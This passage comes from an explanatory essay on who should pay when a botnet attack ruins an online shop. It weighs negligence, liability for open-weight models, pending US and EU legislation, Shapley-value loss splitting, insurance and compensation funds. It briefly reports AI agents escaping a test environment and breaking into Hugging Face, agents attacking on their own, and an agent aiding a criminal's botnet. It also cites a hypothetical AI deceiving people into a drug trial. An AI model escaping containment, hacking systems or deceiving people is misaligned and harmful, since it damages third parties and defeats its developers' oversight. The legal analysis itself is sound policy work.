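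| Can the victim identify the developer? | Only with the attacker's or developer's records | Yes, if the developer tells it |
| What did the victim lose? | Sales | Perhaps data, or the cost of checking its systems |

Anthropic and Irregular could still argue about which of them was careless. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. This illustrates Ramakrishnan's concern that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to look for such incidents or tell anyone about them, which is why he thinks regulators should oversee testing and disclosure.

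In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over a similar incident under California's computer-crime law. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". One difficult question will be whether a company "knowingly" breaks into a computer when its agent does so against its wishes.

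California's attorney general followed with a suit against OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits asked a California court for an order against five AI companies, including Anthropic and Google, over the same kind of incident (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

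None of the plaintiffs in these three cases is a company hacked by an AI agent, and the suits mainly aim to change how developers behave. A win might produce useful rulings on negligence, but it wouldn't necessarily compensate anyone. The California law on autonomous AI wouldn't help the shop much either, because the developer in the example would blame the attacker rather than its own AI agent.

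### What if the model is open-weight?

If the attacker had run the agent at home on an open-weight model, the developer couldn't have seen or stopped the work, so the shop could only argue that releasing the model was careless. A developer that released a model without testing what criminals could do with it might have failed to take reasonable care, particularly if no comparable model was available.

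Causation would depend heavily on when the model was released. The first open-weight model that can build botnets on its own may give attackers something new, but the tenth adds very little. A developer could therefore defend a careless release by pointing to its competitors' earlier careless releases. I find this result uncomfortable, though it follows from the ordinary rule on causation.

The claim is also more complicated if someone has removed the model's refusals or another company has built it into an agent. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be wrong to hold the original developer liable without fault for what others do to its model. Product liability may not apply to models that developers give away, and the EU Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a model into a paid agent, that company is responsible for the agent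 as its manufacturer.

A developer may face less liability if it gives up control of its model by releasing it openly than if it keeps the model on its own servers. This could push companies to release models openly to reduce their liability. But strict liability for every open release could end a practice that lets outsiders study models and keeps a few large companies from controlling the technology. A negligence rule at least lets a court weigh the danger of a particular model against the benefits of releasing it.

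### What legislators have tried

The EU came closest to a general law on claims against AI developers when the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did, if the victim proved the fault and the link was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Directive might have helped the shop show why the agent had helped the attacker. National law would still have decided whether the shop could claim for lost sales, and the shop would still have had to show that the attacker couldn't have carried out the attack without the agent.

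In the United States, most of the proposals are recent:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Require reasonable care against catastrophic harm, with lawsuits by the attorney general | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI LEAD Act | Let people harmed by AI sue developers under federal product liability rules | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
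| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking | Announced in October 2026, not passed |
| CLAIM Act | Make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | Draft from October 2026 |
| RISE Act | Protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals use their AI | Introduced in 2025, not passed |

SB 1047 wouldn't have given victims a claim, since it left enforcement to the state. The AI LEAD Act is more promising because it would treat AI systems as products and appears to count financial injury as harm. Victims would still have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused their harm.

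The bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, deals most directly with hacking. It would make developers and operators of AI agents liable under both civil and criminal law, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The senators were mainly reacting to agents that had attacked on their own, so whether the bill also covers an agent that follows a criminal's instructions would depend on its wording. Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act also responds to harm by agents. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be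 reintroduced.

Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act covers professionals such as doctors and lawyers who use AI in their work, and developers would have to publish information about their models to benefit. It wouldn't affect the shop's claim, since the attacker isn't that kind of user. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress enacted this and courts read "penalise" to include compensation, the shop would have no claim under state law, however careless the developer had been.

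Congress gave gun makers similar protection in 2005. Supporters of a shield for AI can reasonably argue that developers can't foresee every crime, and that 50 different sets of state rules would make it hard to offer a general-purpose model. But negligence law already lets a careful developer win, so a complete shield would mostly benefit careless ones. Congress had not enacted one by early December 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft from September would override state AI laws. Whether it would also override ordinary negligence claims would depend on its final wording.

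## How could the loss be divided?

Under current law, the online shop in the example case would probably bear its €1 million loss alone. Leaving the loss there is a legal choice. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) points out that when the victim of a car accident has to bear the loss, the state has in effect given the person who caused it a right not to pay. Scholars have proposed several ways to shift such losses, and they disagree mainly about who should pay and whether that party must have been careless.

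### Charge whoever could have prevented it most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued that the cost of accidents should fall on the party that can avoid them most cheaply. That party then pays for the precautions and the harm, so it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose unique passwords would have cost €0.50 a camera, or €10,000 for all 20,000. Suppose also that they would have cut the chance of an attack like the one in the example case from 10% to 1%. These probabilities are invented, as are all the others below. The saving would have been:

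0.09 × €1,302,000 = €117,180

The maker should therefore have paid for the passwords, which would have been worthwhile at any price below €5.86 a camera. At €0.50, they would have been worthwhile even if they had lowered the chance of an attack by only 0.8 percentage points, so large errors in the estimates would not change the conclusion.

The maker also had the cheapest precaution:

| Who could act | Precaution | Invented cost |
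|---|---|---|
| Device maker | A unique password on each camera | €10,000 |
| Owners | 15 minutes each to change the password, at €20 an hour | €100,000 |
| Internet providers | Disconnecting every infected home, with a €10 help-desk call from half of them | €100,000 |

The owners' figure is generous, because many of them would never find the password setting. The shop could have bought protection against DDoS attacks, but the attacker could have chosen any of thousands of shops, so all of them would have needed it.

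Vagle (2020) calls makers' weak incentive to take such precautions a moral hazard, which is especially strong in the low-margin business of connected devices.

Rosenzweig (2013), in *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, applied Calabresi's idea to computer security and thought that software makers and internet providers were probably better placed to act than users. He stressed that this is a question of fact. In his example, sparks from a railway threaten hayfields. Spark arrestors would cost the railway $100,000, and leaving the land near the track unused would cost each farmer $5,000. If only one farmer is at risk, he can prevent the fire more cheaply than the railway can, but the railway's solution is cheaper once there are more than 20 farmers. (Rosenzweig writes 100, but his own figures give 20.) A botnet has many victims, so it resembles the case with many farmers, where prevention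 at the source costs less.

According to a summary of his work in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo doubted that courts could identify the cheapest avoider, because technology changes and nobody has an objective measure of social cost. As a partial answer, Calabresi and Melamed would put the loss in uncertain cases on the party that can most easily pay or persuade the right party to act. For example, a brand that orders 20,000 cameras can require unique passwords in its contract with the factory, but a family buying one camera can't.

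Another objection is that the rule can backfire when several parties could prevent the same harm. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) analysed accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows the other's costs. Each party's care lowers the other's chance of having to pay, so both take too little care. They call this a "tragedy of common safety". This problem hardly affects shared passwords, since the maker must know that it can fix them most cheaply. It could matter more for a newly published software flaw, where the maker might count on internet providers to block the attack while the providers wait for the maker's update.

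Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa conclude that fines work better in such cases, because a company pays for breaking the rule whether or not an accident follows. But they assume an ideal regulator, and the UK regulator has apparently not yet fined anyone over a connected device. They also discuss a rule that lets a party recover the cost of its precautions. Under such a rule, an internet provider could disconnect infected cameras and charge the maker for part of the help-desk cost.

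The party that could have avoided the loss most cheaply isn't always the one most to blame. If an app had let owners change the password with one tap, the rule might have made them bear the loss for not doing so. Calabresi and Melamed accept that efficiency is only one ground for a legal rule and that societies also care about who ends up richer or poorer. In the example case, both considerations favor making the maker pay, since it saved €10,000 and strangers bore the resulting loss.

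### Make it a wrong to enable cybercrime

In *The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime* (2005), the law professor Michael Rustad and the sociologist Thomas Koenig propose a new civil wrong that would hold software vendors accountable for defective products that let criminals exploit known weaknesses. They argue that the industry has shifted the cost of making code safe onto its users.

Two years later, Rustad and Koenig's *Extending Learned Hand's Negligence Formula to Information Security Breaches* applied Judge Learned Hand's formula to cases of stolen data. Under the formula, a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the harm. Strictly, P should be the part of the risk that the precaution removes. For the cameras, B is €10,000 and P × L is €117,180, so the maker fails the test by a wide margin.

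This is the same arithmetic as Calabresi's, but the result differs for a careful company. A maker that installs unique passwords and takes every other worthwhile precaution owes nothing for an attack under negligence, but still pays under strict liability. The remaining 1% risk amounts to an expected loss of €13,020, or 65 cents a camera, so the choice of rule makes little difference to the maker but would matter a great deal to a shop that lost €1 million.

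Rustad and Koenig point out that P combines the probability that criminals get hold of the data with the probability that they misuse it. A burglar who steals a laptop probably wants the computer, not the files. A camera with a shared password, however, is close to certain to be hijacked if the internet can reach it, though its maker can't know what the botnet will be used for. Rustad and Koenig admit that the formula is better for analysis than for practical calculation, because the data needed to calculate it rarely exist.

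The theory would also need a change in the law to help the shop. The 2007 article deals with companies that hold their customers' data, and the shop has no such relationship with a camera maker. Courts also don't make careless strangers repay lost sales, and that rule would have to change.

Dividing the loss is also difficult because users contribute to insecurity. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) lists how to treat users who don't install updates among the unsolved questions of software liability. Their carelessness is a poor reason to pay the shop less, since the shop had no control over the cameras.

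*Rebooting Cybertort Law* (Rustad and Koenig, 2005) proposed a limited duty for internet providers to remove or block continuing wrongs. Rosenzweig thinks it would be very unjust to make providers liable without giving them clear authority to act. A duty that begins when a provider receives a precise report of infected addresses would avoid most of that problem.

### Set a minimum standard and protect good practice

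Under negligence law, judges and juries decide what a careful company would have done. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey proposes that legislators decide more of this in advance. Fixed rules would set a minimum standard for the product itself, and a maker whose product broke them would be liable. For less obvious flaws, a maker that had followed good development practices would have a safe harbour from lawsuits.

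Dempsey models his proposal on the building code, which sets requirements for the finished building. He argues that existing frameworks for secure software focus too much on process and don't answer the question "How buggy is too buggy?" His minimum standard would draw on a public list of common software weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation tracks under a U.S. government contract. According to Livesay (2024), in *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*, regulators would base the rules on flaws that attackers routinely exploit. MITRE's list includes default passwords, so the cameras in the example case would almost certainly fail, and the shop wouldn't need an expert to testify about the maker's engineering.

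The objection that technology changes too quickly for a fixed standard is a weak reason to leave default passwords off the list. Mirai showed their danger in 2016, and the advice has hardly changed since. The Record reports that legal scholars have debated software liability since the 1980s without agreeing on what counts as reasonably secure, but regulators could add newer weaknesses as attackers begin to use them.

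The safe harbour is harder to defend. Its supporters can argue that software will never be perfect (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2024, *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*) and that a company shouldn't face ruin over a mistake that good engineers also make. They can also point to copyright law. According to Lawfare, nearly all online services follow the U.S. rules that protect them from liability for their users' copyright infringement, because they value the legal certainty. But those rules require specific acts, such as removing a file after a complaint, which are much easier to check than whether a company developed its software well. A safe harbour for software could therefore end up rewarding good paperwork, and whenever it protects the maker, the victim bears the loss.

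The legal scholar Micah Musser (2025) observes that most American proposals define the standard of care but neglect what happens after a court finds a company liable. In a longer article, *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025), Musser criticises the usual focus on security flaws that hackers exploit to injure software users. The shop wasn't a user of the cameras, so a law built on that model would need to expressly allow strangers to claim and specify for which losses.

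### Make AI developers pay without fault

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that AI developers create risks for others without bearing the cost, and that liability is the most direct remedy. He would apply strict liability to certain harms from AI and add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to account for disasters so large that no company or insurer could pay for them.

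In Weil's example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million. The developer would in effect pay for the catastrophe in advance, because nobody could make it pay afterwards.

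If the botnet carried a 0.001% risk of a €100 billion disaster, this approach would add €1 million to the damages. The extra payment would probably be hard to justify, though. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his academic article, supports punitive damages only where the best way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Teaching an agent to refuse to attack cameras might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

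Weil argues that strict liability discourages only uses whose risks exceed their benefits, in reply to the usual objection that it could hold back useful technology. The earlier login-guessing example fits his argument, because a developer that had to pay for the damage could charge each legitimate user €2 more instead of refusing them all. Weil adds that a company that pays for all the harm has a reason to invent better precautions, while negligence encourages only established ones.

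Current U.S. law is far from this. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they hesitate to award sums many times larger than the actual loss. They would also find it very difficult to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil answers that regulators face the same problem earlier and with less information. That is true, but a regulator doesn't have to turn its estimate into an exact dollar amount.

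Under strict liability, the shop would no longer have to prove carelessness, but it would also still face its hardest problem, which is proving that the AI made a difference.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 forum post, goes further than Weil. Whoever deploys a model would be liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own, including under criminal law. Commenters objected that someone whose dog bites a stranger should pay the medical bill but shouldn't be treated as having bitten the victim. They also predicted that people would set up shell companies to absorb the liability. In the example case, the proposal would make the hosted agent's developer liable. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, the attacker would be the deployer, and the shop would be no better off.

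### Split the shop's loss by added risk

These proposals mostly choose one party to pay. When the harm has several causes, a court could instead divide the loss, but the ordinary test of causation is a poor guide to the shares. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes three firms that poison a salmon pond. The fish die once the pond contains 75 units of poison. One firm adds 50 units, and the other two add 30 each. The fish would have lived without the first firm's poison, but they would still have died if only one of the other firms had added none. Under the test, only the first firm therefore counts as a cause, although it couldn't have killed the fish alone.

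Ferey and Dehez use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each party's share is the harm it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could have joined. The first firm completes the lethal dose in four of the six possible orders, and each of the others does so in one. The first firm therefore pays two thirds, and the others pay one sixth each.

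The same method can divide the shop's €1 million between the default password and the AI agent. Ferey and Dehez look back at harm that has already happened, but here nobody knows whether the attack would have happened without one of the two, so the calculation uses probabilities. Suppose the chance of attack is:

- 10% with both the default password and AI
- 8% with the default password alone
- 1% with AI alone
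- 0.5% with neither

There are only two possible orders:

| | Risk added by the password | Risk added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Password first, then AI | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 points | 10 − 8 = 2 points |
| AI first, then password | 10 − 1 = 9 points | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points |
| Average | 8.25 points | 1.25 points |
| Share of the 10% risk | 82.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of €1,000,000 | €825,000 | €125,000 |

The remaining 0.5 points, or €50,000, belong to neither. They reflect the chance that someone would have attacked the shop anyway.

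Now suppose that AI becomes much better at breaking into cameras that have no default password. The chance of attack with AI alone rises to 12%, and with both to 20%. The other two figures stay the same. The password adds 7.5 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 7.75. AI adds 11.5 or 12, an average of 11.75. Dividing by 20 gives a very different split:

| | AI adds little | AI adds a lot |
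|---|---|---|
| Default password | €825,000 | €387,500 |
| AI | €125,000 | €587,500 |
| Neither | €50,000 | €25,000 |

The maker's share of the blame falls by more than half, but the password is no more acceptable, and the maker's duty to act can remain almost as strong. Unique passwords would cost €10,000 and still cut the chance of attack by 8 percentage points, from 20% to 12%, for an expected saving of 0.08 × €1,302,000 = €104,160.

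If a court asked only whether each factor had more likely than not made the difference, the results would be far more extreme than if it divided the loss. In the first case, the password made the difference in 90% of attacks and AI in 20%, so the maker could owe everything and the developer nothing. In the second, the figures are 40% and 60%, so the developer could owe everything instead.

The method suits this purpose because a party that adds no risk pays nothing, and two parties that add the same risk pay the same. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* argues from similar principles for using the Shapley value to divide the compensation owed by companies in a price-fixing cartel. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) finds that the Shapley value's mathematical assumptions fit basic principles of tort law.

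The plain version ignores how badly each party behaved. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a weighted version matches the two steps in an influential summary of American law, which divides harm first by causation and then by responsibility. In the first case above, the password alone adds 7.5 points and AI alone 0.5, but together they add 9.5. The plain version splits the extra 1.5 points, which exist only because the two were combined, equally. If a court thought the maker three times as much to blame, the maker would take three quarters of them, and the shares would become €862,500 and €87,500. Accounting for blame shifts only €37,500 here because most of the risk came from the password alone.

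### Why the inputs are hard to know

The evidence on what AI adds comes mostly from expert judgement and simplified tests, and small disagreements about it have large effects on how the loss is divided. If the chance with the password alone were 9.5% instead of 8%, AI's share would fall from €125,000 to €50,000. If it were 6%, AI's share would rise to €225,000. An expert for the developer could defend 9.5% and an expert for the maker could defend 6%, and the court would have little basis for choosing between them.

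The size of the loss is also uncertain. Butler cites a report commissioned by Akamai that put the average cost of a denial-of-service attack as high as $1.5 million, but Akamai sells protection against such attacks. Lonestar had difficulty proving its losses, which shows how far an award can fall below a claim.

Even with perfect data, the answer depends on what the court compares:

| What the court asks | Maker | AI developer | Others |
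|---|---|---|---|
| What did the password and AI in general add? | €825,000 | €125,000 | €50,000 to neither |
| What if only this developer had refused, and four in five attackers had switched to an equally good tool? | €885,000 | €25,000 | €90,000 to neither |
| What if the developer took reasonable care, so that its AI counts as part of the background? | €900,000 | €0 | €100,000 to neither |
| What if the attacker also gets a share? | €425,000 | €75,000 | €500,000 to the attacker |

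In the last row, the attacker bears half of the loss because the password and the AI are harmless until the attacker uses them. That seems too lenient for someone who chose to attack the shop. The split makes sense only for dividing the bill among people who have all paid something, since the attacker should owe the victim the full loss.

A real botnet would add more parties. If cameras from 12 makers took part, the court might not be able to tell how much traffic each maker's devices had sent, but it could use a rougher method. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken seek damages from its makers according to market share, because the women couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code by legal scholars, presume equal shares when several activities probably each contributed a little and none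 caused a definite part of the damage. Equal shares would be reasonable for the makers of 12 similar cameras, but not for a careless camera maker and an AI developer whose model added little.

### When a party is bankrupt, abroad or anonymous

A fair division doesn't help the shop if one party can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any responsible party, which can then claim the others' shares from them. This second claim is called recourse, and Ferey and Dehez suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark for dividing the loss at that stage.

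Suppose the court lets the shop recover €950,000, leaving out the €50,000 that belongs to neither party. The shop would receive:

| Situation | Each party pays only its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | €950,000 | €950,000 |
| The maker is bankrupt or out of reach abroad | €125,000 | €950,000, all from the developer |
| Nobody can identify the AI developer | €825,000 | €950,000, all from the maker |
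| Neither can pay or be found | €0 | €0 |

The second row shows why companies with money dislike this rule. The developer would pay 7.6 times its own share, and its claim against the bankrupt maker would be worthless. Plaintiffs would also have a reason to sue the richest company with any connection to the attack. But if each party pays only its own share, the victim, who did nothing wrong, bears the cost of the maker's bankruptcy.

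There is a case for shifting the risk to companies that can manage it. The Cato Institute's *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* explains that indirect liability matters most when the direct wrongdoer can't pay or can't be identified. In its example, a retailer could otherwise avoid liability by using a driver who can't pay. An importer that is liable for a foreign camera maker's share of the loss will choose its suppliers more carefully or demand a guarantee. An AI developer has no such relationship with camera makers, so making it cover their share would do much less to improve cameras.

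Some places use a compromise, such as Texas, where a defendant generally has to cover the others' shares only if its own share is above 50%. In the case where AI adds little, the maker would have to cover the others' shares and the developer would not. Where AI adds a lot, the reverse would be true. The threshold makes the uncertain estimates even more important, because a developer with a 51% share could pay far more than one with a 49% share.

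Joint and several liability works only if at least one liable party can pay. For very large disasters, Weil thinks it would increase the amount victims could recover by less than a factor of ten.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could ensure that money to compensate victims is available before an attack happens. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, compare it with compulsory car insurance, which guarantees victims minimum protection. They note that people who misuse AI often can't pay for the harm, which raises the question of whether developers should be liable instead. Weil would require developers to carry more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor show that it had enough money of its own couldn't release the model.

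Insurance premiums could also give camera makers a reason to improve security, as regulation does. If a policy covered the whole €1,302,000 loss, a fair premium for cameras with a shared password would be 10% of that sum, or €6.51 a camera. With unique passwords it would be 1%, or 65 cents. The maker would save €5.86 a camera in premiums by spending 50 cents on unique passwords. The insurer could check that the passwords differ by buying two cameras and comparing their logins.

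Compulsory insurance works only if insurers check each maker's security. If they charged every maker the same average premium, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. Insurers would also have little past data for estimating AI's part in an attack. The insurance rule would need enforcement too, since a seller that ignores the password rules may ignore it as well. Customs officers or marketplaces could check for an insurance certificate more easily than for a hidden Telnet password.

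Losses are harder to divide when one fault affects many products. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues warn that many products may depend on a few AI models, so a single fault could produce many claims at once. A chip supplier's software used in many camera brands creates the same risk. For extreme losses in the U.S. nuclear industry, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to carry insurance but limits their liability and leaves much of the remaining risk to the public. Weil rejects this model for advanced AI because it would remove the developer's reason to prevent the worst outcomes. A liability cap is easier to accept for camera makers because their possible losses are much smaller and the main precautions they can take are already well known.

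### A compensation fund

A fund could pay victims when nobody else does. EU countries already require a national body to compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A similar fund for botnet attacks would suit cases where the attacker is anonymous and the devices come from dozens of brands, because victims wouldn't have to prove anyone's share of the blame.

A levy on connected devices could pay for the fund. If 200 million devices were sold in a year and the fund paid €100,000 for each of 1,000 attacks, the levy would be 50 cents a device, the same as the cost of the unique password in the example. A flat levy would charge careful and careless makers the same amount and give neither a reason to improve. A lower levy for products that pass an independent test would encourage makers to improve. Fines could supply some of the money. The fund could also try to recover its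 payments from makers and attackers, which would be more efficient than thousands of victims trying separately.

The fund would also have to limit what it repays. If it covered every lost sale, shops would have less reason to buy protection against DDoS attacks, and some would exaggerate their losses. If it paid 80% of a proven loss, up to a cap, the shop in the example case would bear €200,000 itself.

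Moving a loss always costs money. Calabresi and Melamed cite the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's view that losses should stay where they fall unless society clearly gains by shifting them. This is a strong argument against processing 20,000 separate €15 claims. It would be much cheaper for the maker to make a single payment to a consumer organisation, or for each internet provider to credit €15 to affected customers' bills and then charge the maker.
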